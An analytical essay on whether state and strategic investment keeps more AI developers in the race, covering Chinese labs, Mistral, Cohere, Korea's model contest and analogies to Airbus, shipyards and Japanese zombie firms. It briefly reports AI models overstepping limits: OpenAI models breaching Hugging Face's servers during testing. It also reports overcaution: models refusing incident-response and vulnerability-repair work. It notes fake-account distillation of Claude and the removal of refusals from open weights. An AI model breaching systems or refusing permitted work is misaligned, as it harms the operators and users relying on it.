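Low costs explain a lot of this, at least up to 2025. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, at about $5.6m. That excludes research, failed experiments and buying the chips, but a hedge fund can afford that much. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, so each can copy what worked for the others. They may also have learned from American models secretly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from Claude for training.

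The timing also counts against state support as the main explanation. All six tigers started before the national AI fund existed, and DeepSeek caught up with them before it had any outside shareholders. Open release makes training cheaper for everyone, but, as 01.AI found, a company has less reason to train its own model when it can download DeepSeek's for free.

Low costs are a weaker explanation for 2026, when DeepSeek raised about $23bn in five months. An analyst in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters next year, compared with about 2 trillion for DeepSeek's now. Spending on computing could rise several-fold.

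Enthusiastic investors probably funded more of this year's spending than the state did. The state has encouraged this investment without providing the money itself. In June the Shanghai stock exchange made it easier for AI developers to list before they have much revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). This moves the risk to ordinary shareholders, who can also lose their enthusiasm. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell, and DeepSeek raised extra money partly in case the AI boom ends. If it ends, state funds will have to decide whether to support developers that other investors have abandoned. They have rarely faced that choice so far. The jump in their share between DeepSeek's two funding rounds is only weak evidence of what they would do, because private investors were keen to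 buy as well.

### When money can't buy enough chips

American export controls limit how many advanced chips reach China, which makes extra money less useful. The Information reported that in the four months DeepSeek took to raise its October round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15m yuan to 19m. That is more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent the whole 105.5bn-yuan round on these servers, it would get as many as a buyer elsewhere could get for about $3bn. Higher chip prices were one reason it doubled the size of the round.

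Suppose that 10,000 servers reach China in a year and developers have 150bn yuan to spend on them, so each costs 15m yuan. If a state fund gives a new developer another 40bn yuan to spend, the price rises to 19m yuan, but there are still 10,000 servers. The new developer gets about 2,100 of them, leaving about 7,900 for the others. The state's money therefore adds a competitor but weakens the country's strongest developers.

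In practice, the supply of computing is less rigid, because high prices attract smugglers, Huawei sells Chinese-made chips, and developers can rent computing abroad. Chinese demand was also not the only cause of higher server prices, since a worldwide memory shortage contributed. But if chips are scarcer than money, buying shares in developers mostly changes which of them gets the chips. The Big Fund's investments in chipmaking could eventually do more to keep extra developers going, because more Chinese chips would ease the shortage for all of them.

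Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, argues that Washington restricted chips but not capital, so Western banks can now help Moonshot raise up to $5bn. The server prices suggest that closing this gap would slow Chinese developers less than one might think, because with less money they would bid less for the same chips, although fewer smuggled chips might arrive.

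### Followers that leaders notice

Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to close most of the usual seven-month gap between the best Chinese and American models. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong with Kimi K3 Launch* (2026), and its release triggered a sell-off in technology shares. By mid-November, on harder tests and against newer rivals, Moonshot was about 20 points behind Anthropic.

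American officials treat Chinese developers as rivals, however large the gap between the two countries' developers. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and after Moonshot released K3, a White House official accused the company of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips. American companies are less consistent. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have been discussing deals to host K3 on their clouds and share the revenue with Moonshot, although Google competes directly with Moonshot.

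It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers make their rivals move faster. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model caused an earlier fall in technology shares, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but it had already promised the model for around that time. If R1 did hurry OpenAI, Chinese state funds had little to do with it, because Liang's hedge fund was still financing DeepSeek.

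## Do other governments keep national champions in the race?

Outside the United States, China and the Gulf, the best-known developers with government support are Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and several companies in South Korea. Their governments treat them as national champions, companies a state supports because it wants a domestic producer. All were followers at the end of 2026. Private investors supplied most of the money for the two largest, Mistral and Cohere.

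### Who pays for Mistral

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It has since raised about €5.7bn in equity, plus some debt.

| Date | Sum | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105m | Lightspeed, an American venture firm |
| December 2023 | €385m | Andreessen Horowitz, another American venture firm |
| June 2024 | €468m in shares, €132m in debt | General Catalyst, a third |
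| September 2025 | €1.7bn | ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, with €1.3bn |
| March 2026 | $830m in debt | Seven banks, for a data centre near Paris |
| September 2026 | €3bn | Samsung, which led the round |

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has owned shares in Mistral since 2023, but how much it paid isn't public. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 investors in the latest round, and at least four have ties to a state: Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the Belgian state-controlled bank Belfius and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round and belongs to the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation in Europe’s largest tech equity*, though a private firm, EQT, manages it. The list includes so many foreign investors that Boero (2026), in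 *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asked whether Mistral was still a French company.

If any single funder was decisive for Mistral, it was probably ASML in 2025. If ASML hadn't invested and nobody had taken its place, Mistral would have raised €400m instead of €1.7bn. But ASML hasn't given up any return so far. It bought in at a valuation of €11.7bn, and a year later new investors valued Mistral at more than €18bn before adding their own money, so ASML's shares in Mistral had risen by roughly half.

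The French state also helps Mistral as a customer and promoter. Its armed forces signed a framework agreement with the company at the end of 2025, and President Macron has told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. If a ministry buys a weaker model because it is French, the taxpayer is paying for independence, much as the government in the $10bn example did, but buying a model because the ministry needs one that runs on its own computers is an ordinary purchase.

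### Large 4

Mistral released its largest model, Large 4, as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. It trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

Mistral's finished model scores 26 on Artificial Analysis' index, tenth of the 23 models compared in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Anthropic's best model scored 65 in November, and Moonshot's was about 18 points ahead of Mistral's. Mistral's preview had scored 38 on an older, easier version of the index. That made it the best model from outside the US and China, but *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) listed four Chinese developers with better open models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already passed 50 in early June.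 If those scores are comparable with the preview's, Mistral was well over four months behind.

Large 4 does better at programming. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 but behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9% (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The preview scored 28%, so three more weeks of training helped a lot. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities. But Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it.

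Mistral is therefore a follower, far behind the leaders. It also seems cheap to keep going. Running 4,000 chips for two months takes about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $29m at a rental price of $5 per chip-hour. Even if research and failed experiments cost ten times as much on top of that, the €3bn round could pay for several such models. Catching up would probably take much more money, since OpenAI expects to burn slightly more than €3bn in an average month of 2026.

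### What customers want from a follower

Mistral's customers have a reason to pay for a model that isn't the best, because they could lose access to American ones. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" is now the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Stock has a commercial interest in saying so, but the suspension is evidence that the risk is real.

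Suppose a bank would lose $5m for every day its AI systems stopped working, and thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a 20-day interruption. The expected loss is $10m a year, so the bank should be willing to pay up to that much for a backup that handles its own tasks just as well. The backup can be a year behind the frontier if those tasks are easy enough. This demand can keep a follower in business without a subsidy, while giving it little reason to try to catch up with the leaders.

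A bank can also download a Chinese model as a backup instead of relying on Mistral. The software platform Hugging Face used one in July, after OpenAI models breached its servers during testing and Anthropic's models refused much of the work of responding. A European champion adds most for customers who trust neither American access nor Chinese software, and governments are probably among the main ones.

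### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500m, mostly from German companies such as Bosch and the retailer Schwarz Group, though much of this was research funding and promised orders rather than payment for shares. German politicians were enthusiastic, and the state of Baden-Württemberg used its software, but public money was a small part of the funding. By 2024 the company had moved from competing on large models to helping organisations use them.

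In April 2026 Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, said it would merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The two agreed terms in September, in a deal reportedly worth $20bn (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*). The merger leaves Canada and Germany with one national champion between them instead of two.

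In 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240m for computing. On 29 October 2026 it committed up to C$1.6bn ($1.14bn) for shares in the company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls this a commercial investment. The stake is controversial in Canada, according to Riehl's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). It is part of a funding round that Cohere hopes will reach C$7bn, at a valuation of C$35.7bn. Schwarz Group leads the round with $600m, and Nvidia is also investing, according to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026).

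If the round fills, the Canadian government will have supplied about 23% of it. Without that money, Cohere would still have had up to C$5.4bn (about $3.9bn), which is plenty for a company trailing the leaders. Private investors had some reason to invest, since Cohere's annual recurring revenue grew more than 165% in the year to September.

Canada may have been paying its C$1.6bn more to keep Cohere in the country than to keep it in business. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters there and to invest about $1.2bn in Canadian computing by 2030, slightly more than the government is putting in. Even a fast-growing developer that could raise money from investors seeking returns could move to California, or sell itself to an American company as Inflection and Adept more or less did. The government's money could still keep an extra developer independent if the alternative was a sale.

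Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE to build* describes the C$7bn as support for Cohere's ambition to build frontier models. The total is about US$5bn, a ninth of what OpenAI expects to burn this year.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has tried from the start to make continued support depend on performance. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants to build models independently of foreign ones. The teams were the internet company Naver's cloud business, the telecoms company SK Telecom, the LG group's AI laboratory, the games company NC's AI business, and a start-up called Upstage. The budget was about 530bn won (roughly $380m) for chips, data and researchers. The ministry planned to assess the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two were left in 2027. The target was at least 95% of the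 performance of the world's leading models, so even a winning team could meet it while still behind them.

The first judgement came in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and users' assessments for 25. LG came top in all three parts. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI scored too low, and Naver broke the rule on independence because its model processed images with a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen.

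Korea's contest makes the threat to cut off funding more believable than in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. The ministry announced in advance that it would cut teams, and it always has a better team to fund, so it can drop one without being left with none. It was also willing to drop Naver, one of the country's best-known technology companies.

But the ministry then reopened the contest to fill a vacant place. The eliminated teams, Naver and NC AI, could have applied again, but both declined, and in February the place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies. Four teams went into the next stage, which the ministry planned to judge around August 2026.

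Even a strict contest only decides who gets public money. Naver can pay for its own models from search and shopping, and LG and SK Telecom also have large businesses behind them. The decision probably matters most for Upstage and Motif, which have no such backing. The independence rule makes the teams do expensive work that they could have copied. That may slow them down now, but it gives the country more people who know how to train a model from scratch, which seems to be much of the rule's purpose.

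### Two billion dollars a day

Japan has subsidised computing for its AI developers since 2024 through a programme called GENIAC. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1tn over five years on a domestic model, with SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks involved.

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has up to £500m and backs start-ups with investments and access to public supercomputers. In April 2026 it took part in a $1.1bn funding round for Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. American venture firms led the round, so Ineffable would probably exist without the fund.

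The European Union spends mainly on computing that many developers can share. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told EU leaders in November 2026 that seven large computing centres would cost about €30bn. Private partners are supposed to pay for much of that.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend roughly $730bn on capital expenditure in 2026, or $2bn a day. The table shows how long each public scheme's funding would last at that rate.

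| Scheme | Approximate sum | Time at $2bn a day |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | $0.4bn | 5 hours |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | $0.7bn | 8 hours |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | $1.1bn | 14 hours |
| Japan's five-year plan | $6.5bn | 3 days |
| The EU's seven computing centres | $35bn | 2½ weeks |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies also build warehouses and serve cloud customers, and a small developer doesn't need to do either. DeepSeek got the leaders' attention while spending far less than Japan plans to. But the government schemes spread their money over several years, and most divide it among several recipients.

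### The American backstop

The United States has several frontier developers and doesn't need to create a champion, so the question is whether the government would rescue one. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee, or "backstop", could help finance the company's data centres.

A loan guarantee can be worth a lot to a borrower even if the government never pays out. Suppose lenders can earn 4% safely, and think there is a 5% chance each year that a borrower will fail and repay nothing. They need to charge about 9.5% to earn the same return on average. With a guarantee they can charge 4%, which saves the borrower about $550m a year on a loan of $10bn. The expected cost to the taxpayer is about $520m a year, but it goes unseen in most years because the government pays nothing.

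Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He added that the country had at least five major frontier developers: "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman agreed that a company that makes bad decisions should fail. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but did not want them for its data centres. In October, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Such a credit lowers training costs for every developer but does not commit the government to rescuing any of them.

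Sacks's argument is good if a single developer fails because its models are poor or it overspent. OpenAI's customers could move to Anthropic or Google, and another developer could rent its data centres, perhaps cheaply. The argument works less well if investors lose faith in the whole industry, because the developers that were supposed to replace OpenAI would be short of money too. Because of its computing commitments, OpenAI's failure could also hurt builders and lenders that matter more to Washington than OpenAI does.

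It is also easy to announce that there will be no rescue when no developer is failing. A social media post probably lowers a developer's expectation of a rescue less than refusing an actual request would.

### Public shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The following April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. The fund would own long-term assets, including shares in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to provide the initial money.

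Whether the fund would support developers depends on how it got its shares. If companies gave it existing shares, they would get no new cash. If it bought new shares, it would be another wealthy investor, but it would own shares in many companies and so have little reason to favour OpenAI.

A large public holding might still make rescues more likely, because a government with its own money at stake would find it harder to refuse one. If the fund owned 5% of a developer worth $1tn, the developer's collapse would cost citizens $50bn, and they would complain to politicians. Spreading the money across hundreds of companies would reduce this risk, but by less than usual if AI had driven up most of their share prices and they then fell together.

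### Do champions speed up the leaders?

For now, national champions mostly give customers more choice and governments some independence. No developer from Europe, Canada, Japan or South Korea was among the six that Artificial Analysis counted near the top in July 2026, when the field was at its most crowded. A model 39 points behind the best one does not pressure the leading developers to move faster.

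National champions could get closer to the frontier without a huge increase in public money. If private investors abandoned the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to cut their training budgets, while developers with a committed state behind them could keep theirs. The gap would then narrow because the frontier had slowed down. The champions could also find a much cheaper way to train, as DeepSeek partly did. And governments are sometimes more patient than expected, as they were with Airbus.

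A follower can affect safety without making anyone hurry. Mistral, for example, lobbied over the EU's AI Act and releases models that it can't recall. It tested Large 4 with cybersecurity experts and government authorities before publishing the weights, and reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in three standard tests. But Maier notes that anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

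## Did strategic money prolong competition in other industries?

European governments used public money to create Airbus, which is still Boeing's main rival in large airliners. China used public money to add dozens of shipyards, many of which closed when ship prices collapsed. In the 1990s, Japanese banks helped failing companies stay open because admitting the losses would have hurt the banks.

### How Europe paid for Airbus

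Airbus began in 1970 and became a joint venture of France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their governments gave it loans, called launch aid, to develop new aircraft. It had to repay them only to the extent that it made a profit. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, point out that such loans are closer to shares than to debt.

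The governments had to be patient. Airbus delivered only 57 A300s, its first model, between 1974 and 1978, and sales didn't rise sharply until 1979. Every new airliner loses money at first, because the maker pays for the design in advance and production costs fall only with practice, so Airbus's losses in those years didn't prove that it was a bad investment.

Baldwin and Krugman therefore simulated the competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767, which entered service in 1982. They assumed that a 1% rise in price makes airlines buy about 2% fewer planes. On that assumption, the A300 loses about $1.5bn in 1974 dollars, discounted at 5% a year, so ordinary investors would have turned it down. The loss is $0.3bn if airlines care less about price and about $2bn if they care more. Boeing estimated the subsidy at $10–12bn.

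In a comment published with the paper, the economist Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from their model instead of measuring it. They had also assumed that Boeing received none, although its military work may have helped pay for its research.

A World Trade Organization panel later concluded that, without launch aid, Airbus could not have launched all its planes when it did. The aid came as loans, and a loan is a subsidy if a private lender would have charged more for the same risk. Airbus (2019) called American complaints about illegal subsidies a myth because it has to repay the loans with interest, but that doesn't show that it pays a market rate.

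Public lenders still support Airbus. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank announced a record €3bn of financing for the company's research and development, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). The US trade representative objected, and the EU denied that the loan was a trade-distorting subsidy. Airbus could probably borrow from commercial banks by now, so the loan is weak evidence that it still depends on governments.

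### A subsidy that scares off a rival

In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government could, in theory, not only add a competitor to a market but also deter a foreign one and capture the profit for its own company. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explains this argument with an invented market that has room for only one planemaker. The table shows each company's profit, with the effect of a European subsidy of 10 in brackets.

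| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 (+5 with subsidy) | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 (110 with subsidy) | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start and decides first. Without the subsidy, Boeing builds and Airbus stays out to avoid losing 5. If Europe promises the subsidy before Boeing decides, Airbus will build whatever Boeing does. Boeing would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Europe spends 10 to gain a profit of 100 that would have gone to Boeing, and the market still has only one planemaker.

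This works only if the American government does nothing. If it also promises Boeing 10, both companies build and each earns 5, but each government has paid 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if its company had stayed out. Either government could save that 5 by withdrawing its support. A government that values having its own planemaker at more than 5 will keep paying, even if it knows that the other government will too. Two strategic funders can therefore keep two companies in a market with room for one. The United States and China could end up in the same position over AI, though so far private investors have funded most developers in both countries.

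The A300's subsidy did not deter Boeing from competing. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, Airbus sells 398 A300s and Boeing sells 573 767s. Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged about a third more and earned about $5.3bn more. European customers gained almost exactly what the subsidy cost European taxpayers, so Europe roughly broke even, while the United States lost about $3bn overall.

### The planemakers that left

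At the start of the 1970s the United States had three makers of large airliners: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each brought out a three-engined wide-bodied jet, and the two were so similar that there weren't enough customers for both. After heavy losses, Lockheed gave up civil aircraft. McDonnell Douglas largely withdrew from wide-bodied jets but kept selling smaller ones.

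The two American companies, not Airbus, did most of the damage to each other. Both were delivering their new jets by 1972, and they were already in a war of attrition when the first A300 arrived two years later. The A300 was also smaller and had a shorter range than their jets.

Airbus therefore filled a gap more than it crowded the market. Baldwin and Krugman thought that without Airbus, Boeing would have had almost a monopoly in wide-bodied aircraft. If AI developers that depend on ordinary investors drop out for their own reasons, strategic money could similarly keep the number of competitors from falling without raising it.

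### Eighty-four extra shipyards

Around 2000, China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. Its government made shipbuilding a strategic industry in the five-year plan that began in 2006, and by 2009 China was the world's largest shipbuilder. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates how much of this growth came from subsidies.

Nobody publishes reliable figures for these subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from how the costs of Chinese yards changed when the policies began. They had data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to 2014. In their model, the owner of a Chinese yard decides every quarter how much to build, how much to invest and whether to close. The owner closes the yard if selling it off is worth more than its expected future profits. Subsidies raise those expected profits and so delay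 closure. They also make it cheaper to open a new yard.

Barwick and colleagues then ran the model with and without the subsidies. With them, 143 yards opened in China between 2006 and 2013 and 38 closed, a net gain of 105. Without them, 64 opened and 43 closed, a net gain of 21. Of the 84 extra yards, 79 came from more openings and only five from fewer closures. The subsidies helped yards survive somewhat more than that suggests, because you would expect more closures with so many more yards.

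The subsidies came to about 624bn yuan ($91bn), nearly half the industry's revenue in those years. Most of the money encouraged new yards to open, which was the least effective way to spend it. The last column shows how much extra long-run profit Chinese yards would have made per yuan if the government had used only that type of subsidy.

| Type of subsidy | Examples | Estimated total, 2006–13 | Extra profit per yuan |
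|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, quick licences | 431bn yuan | 0.32 yuan |
| Production | Cheap steel, loans to ship buyers | 156bn yuan | 0.50 yuan |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax breaks | 37bn yuan | 0.74 yuan |

The three types of subsidy together generated only 0.18 yuan of profit per yuan spent. Cheap land attracted inefficient owners, and the other subsidies then helped them stay. Shipyards also stood idle more often. Without any subsidies, Chinese yards would have built 19% more for their size in the slump of 2009 to 2013.

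About 70% of the extra output that resulted from China's subsidies replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. The subsidies reduced South Korea's share of the world market from 48% to 39%, and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Profits at their yards fell by 144bn yuan, almost as much as gross profits rose at Chinese yards. But foreign yards in the simulation can cut production and can't close, so the study doesn't establish whether China drove any of them out of business.

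### How the support ended

Ship prices collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. The next year the Chinese government stopped approving new yards, and from 2013 it gave priority to yards on an official "White List". The number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

The government didn't choose the survivors especially well. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 firms on its list with the 56 that they expected to be most profitable, and only 31 were on both. The government's list contained more state-owned firms than theirs. If China ever reduces its number of AI developers in the same way, the remaining ones may be the best connected rather than the best at training models.

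The return on the subsidies also depended on timing. The government handed out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008. Barwick and colleagues found that production and investment subsidies returned 38% of their cost if the government paid them only in the boom, but 70% if only in the slump. Subsidies return less in a boom because yards are already busy, expansion is expensive, and the money attracts weak firms. Most strategic money for AI has also arrived during a boom. If investors lost interest, the same money might do more to keep good developers going, and it would be more likely to determine which ones survive.

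Subsidies to shipyards worked better when they had a fixed end date than when they were permanent, and better still when only the more efficient shipyards received them. South Korea's AI contest has both features, since it ends in 2027 and drops the weakest teams.

Barwick and colleagues describe similar crowds of small firms in other Chinese industries that received support in the 1990s and 2000s, including steel, cars and solar panels. But government money doesn't always have this effect. South Korea's support for heavy industry in the late 1970s strengthened a few large conglomerates.

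### Japan's zombie companies

Japanese share prices fell about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land prices roughly halved in the decade after 1992. Many companies could no longer pay their debts. A bank that admitted a borrower could not pay had to record a loss, which could leave it with less capital than international rules required. It usually had to set aside 70% of the value of a loan at risk, but at most 15% if it gave the borrower easier terms.

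Many banks therefore kept lending, hoping that the borrower would recover or the government would pay. The government also pressed them to lend more to small and medium-sized companies. These banks were lending to protect themselves rather than to seek national influence, with little regard for what the loans would earn.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, called the borrowers zombies and identified them by the interest they paid. They estimated the minimum interest each listed company would have owed if it had borrowed on the terms reserved for the best customers, and counted it as a zombie if it paid less. They did not use profits to identify zombies, because industries full of them would then have looked unprofitable by definition.

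Between 5% and 15% of listed companies were zombies in the years up to 1993, and more than 25% were in every year from 1995 to 2002. Many stayed that way for a long time. In 2002 zombies held about 15% of listed companies' total assets, and well over half of that belonged to companies that had been zombies for three years in a row.

### The damage to healthy companies

Zombie companies harmed their competitors by keeping customers and workers who would otherwise have moved to healthier companies. They held prices down and wages up, so healthy companies earned less and had less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing investment by healthy companies that operated in industries with more zombies and in industries with fewer.

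If zombie companies had stayed as rare as they were before 1993, the typical healthy wholesaler would have invested an extra amount equal to 43% of its capital over the next ten years, more than three and a half years' worth of its investment. Industries with many zombies may also have had worse prospects, which could explain part of this shortfall. A more cautious estimate, based only on how much worse healthy companies did than the zombies around them, is 17%, still more than a year's investment.

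The banks' motives also affected which companies got help. Caballero and colleagues cite research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, who found that companies doing badly often received more credit between 1993 and 1999. A company's main bank was more likely than other banks to lend to it in bad times, especially if the bank was weak itself or belonged to the same business group. Banks outside the group didn't behave this way. This fits Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that a funder that has already put money into a project finds it hard to refuse more.

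Amazon would face a similar temptation if a developer it partly owned were failing. But it has no minimum capital requirement to meet, so it would be freer than a Japanese bank to accept the loss.

Some of the zombie firms may have been worth lending to. Peek and Chakraborty argue in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* that a company can have too much debt and still be good at what it does. A loan that lets such a company invest or reorganise isn't necessarily a waste. The same could be true of funding for an AI developer that has an excellent model but signed too many computing contracts.

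### What carries over to AI

Of the three cases, only Airbus is clearly a lasting competitor added by strategic money. China's subsidies added many shipyards at once, but the industry then shrank by almost half. In Japan, the money mainly delayed exits. In all three cases, strategic money took business or investment from healthier competitors, though none of the studies identifies a rival that closed because of it. Economists tend to study large and controversial programmes, so three cases can't establish how often strategic money has these effects.

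The shipyard result applies best to governments that help start new developers, as some Chinese cities do. It applies less to a fund like Abu Dhabi's MGX, which buys shares in existing developers. Those developers are more like the Japanese borrowers, except that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing and most zombie firms weren't.

Foreign competition should make AI developers harder to keep in business than Japanese builders or shopkeepers were. Zombie firms held about 20% of assets in Japanese construction in the late 1990s but under 10% in manufacturing. Caballero and colleagues suggest that manufacturers faced global competition, so protecting them would have required enormous subsidies. Foreign companies took over many troubled Japanese carmakers. AI developers also compete globally, and a bank or government that covers a developer's losses can't stop a foreign rival from releasing a better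 model.

Waiting for a competitor to succeed also costs much more in AI. A successful airliner stays on sale for around 20 years, so Airbus could spend five years finding customers for the A300 and still have most of the plane's sales life ahead. A frontier model is out of date within months. If the cost of training keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a developer that needs five years to succeed will end up paying about 500 times as much for each model. A funder that wants to create an AI equivalent of Airbus would have to pay for one new model after another, unless its developer settled for following the leaders at lower cost.

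AI also differs in what the winner is expected to gain. Shipyards and planemakers sold established products, and a company that came second could still stay in business. In AI, some funders believe that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system will gain a lasting advantage. An ordinary investor who believes this may abandon a developer that falls behind, but a government that fears what a foreign winner would do may fund that developer to catch up. Strategic money could then prolong competition more in AI than it did in shipbuilding, and the supported developers would be under more pressure to hurry.

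Economists measured the damage in these industries as idle docks, lower profits and lost investment. A badly built ship endangered the people on board but not other shipyards. An accident with a powerful AI system could harm rival developers and people who had never used it, so an extra AI developer could do much more damage than wasting money.

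## Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

In most economic models of AI races, adding an equally strong developer makes a disaster more likely. In one, the second developer creates the danger and later ones slightly reduce it. The models differ mainly on whether a newcomer brings a danger of its own. They are less helpful about a developer that trails well behind, the kind that strategic money often supports.

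### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works. An AI that doesn't work causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of one.

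The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 5, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is five times what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins and takes no risks, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

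Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. When safety is incomplete, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). It rises with the number of teams because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

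The table shows the chance of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1. At those values, the chance is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

When every team's capability is public, an extra team always raises the risk. The same is true when no team knows any capability, including its own, unless μ is so large that all the teams choose complete safety.

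The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. An extra team then raises the risk if μ is low and reduces it if μ is high. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With full enmity, a third team raises the risk when μ is below about 5. At that value the chance of disaster is only about 5%, so extra teams help mainly in races that are already fairly safe.

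Enmity between teams can matter more than the number of teams. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities and μ at 1, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 67%. Going from two teams to three at full enmity raises it only from 50% to 67%. A government that pays for a developer because it fears a foreign winner may therefore add danger through that fear as well as by adding a competitor.

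### The hurdle for one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always uses 5% of its computing for safety and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys every developer's future profits.

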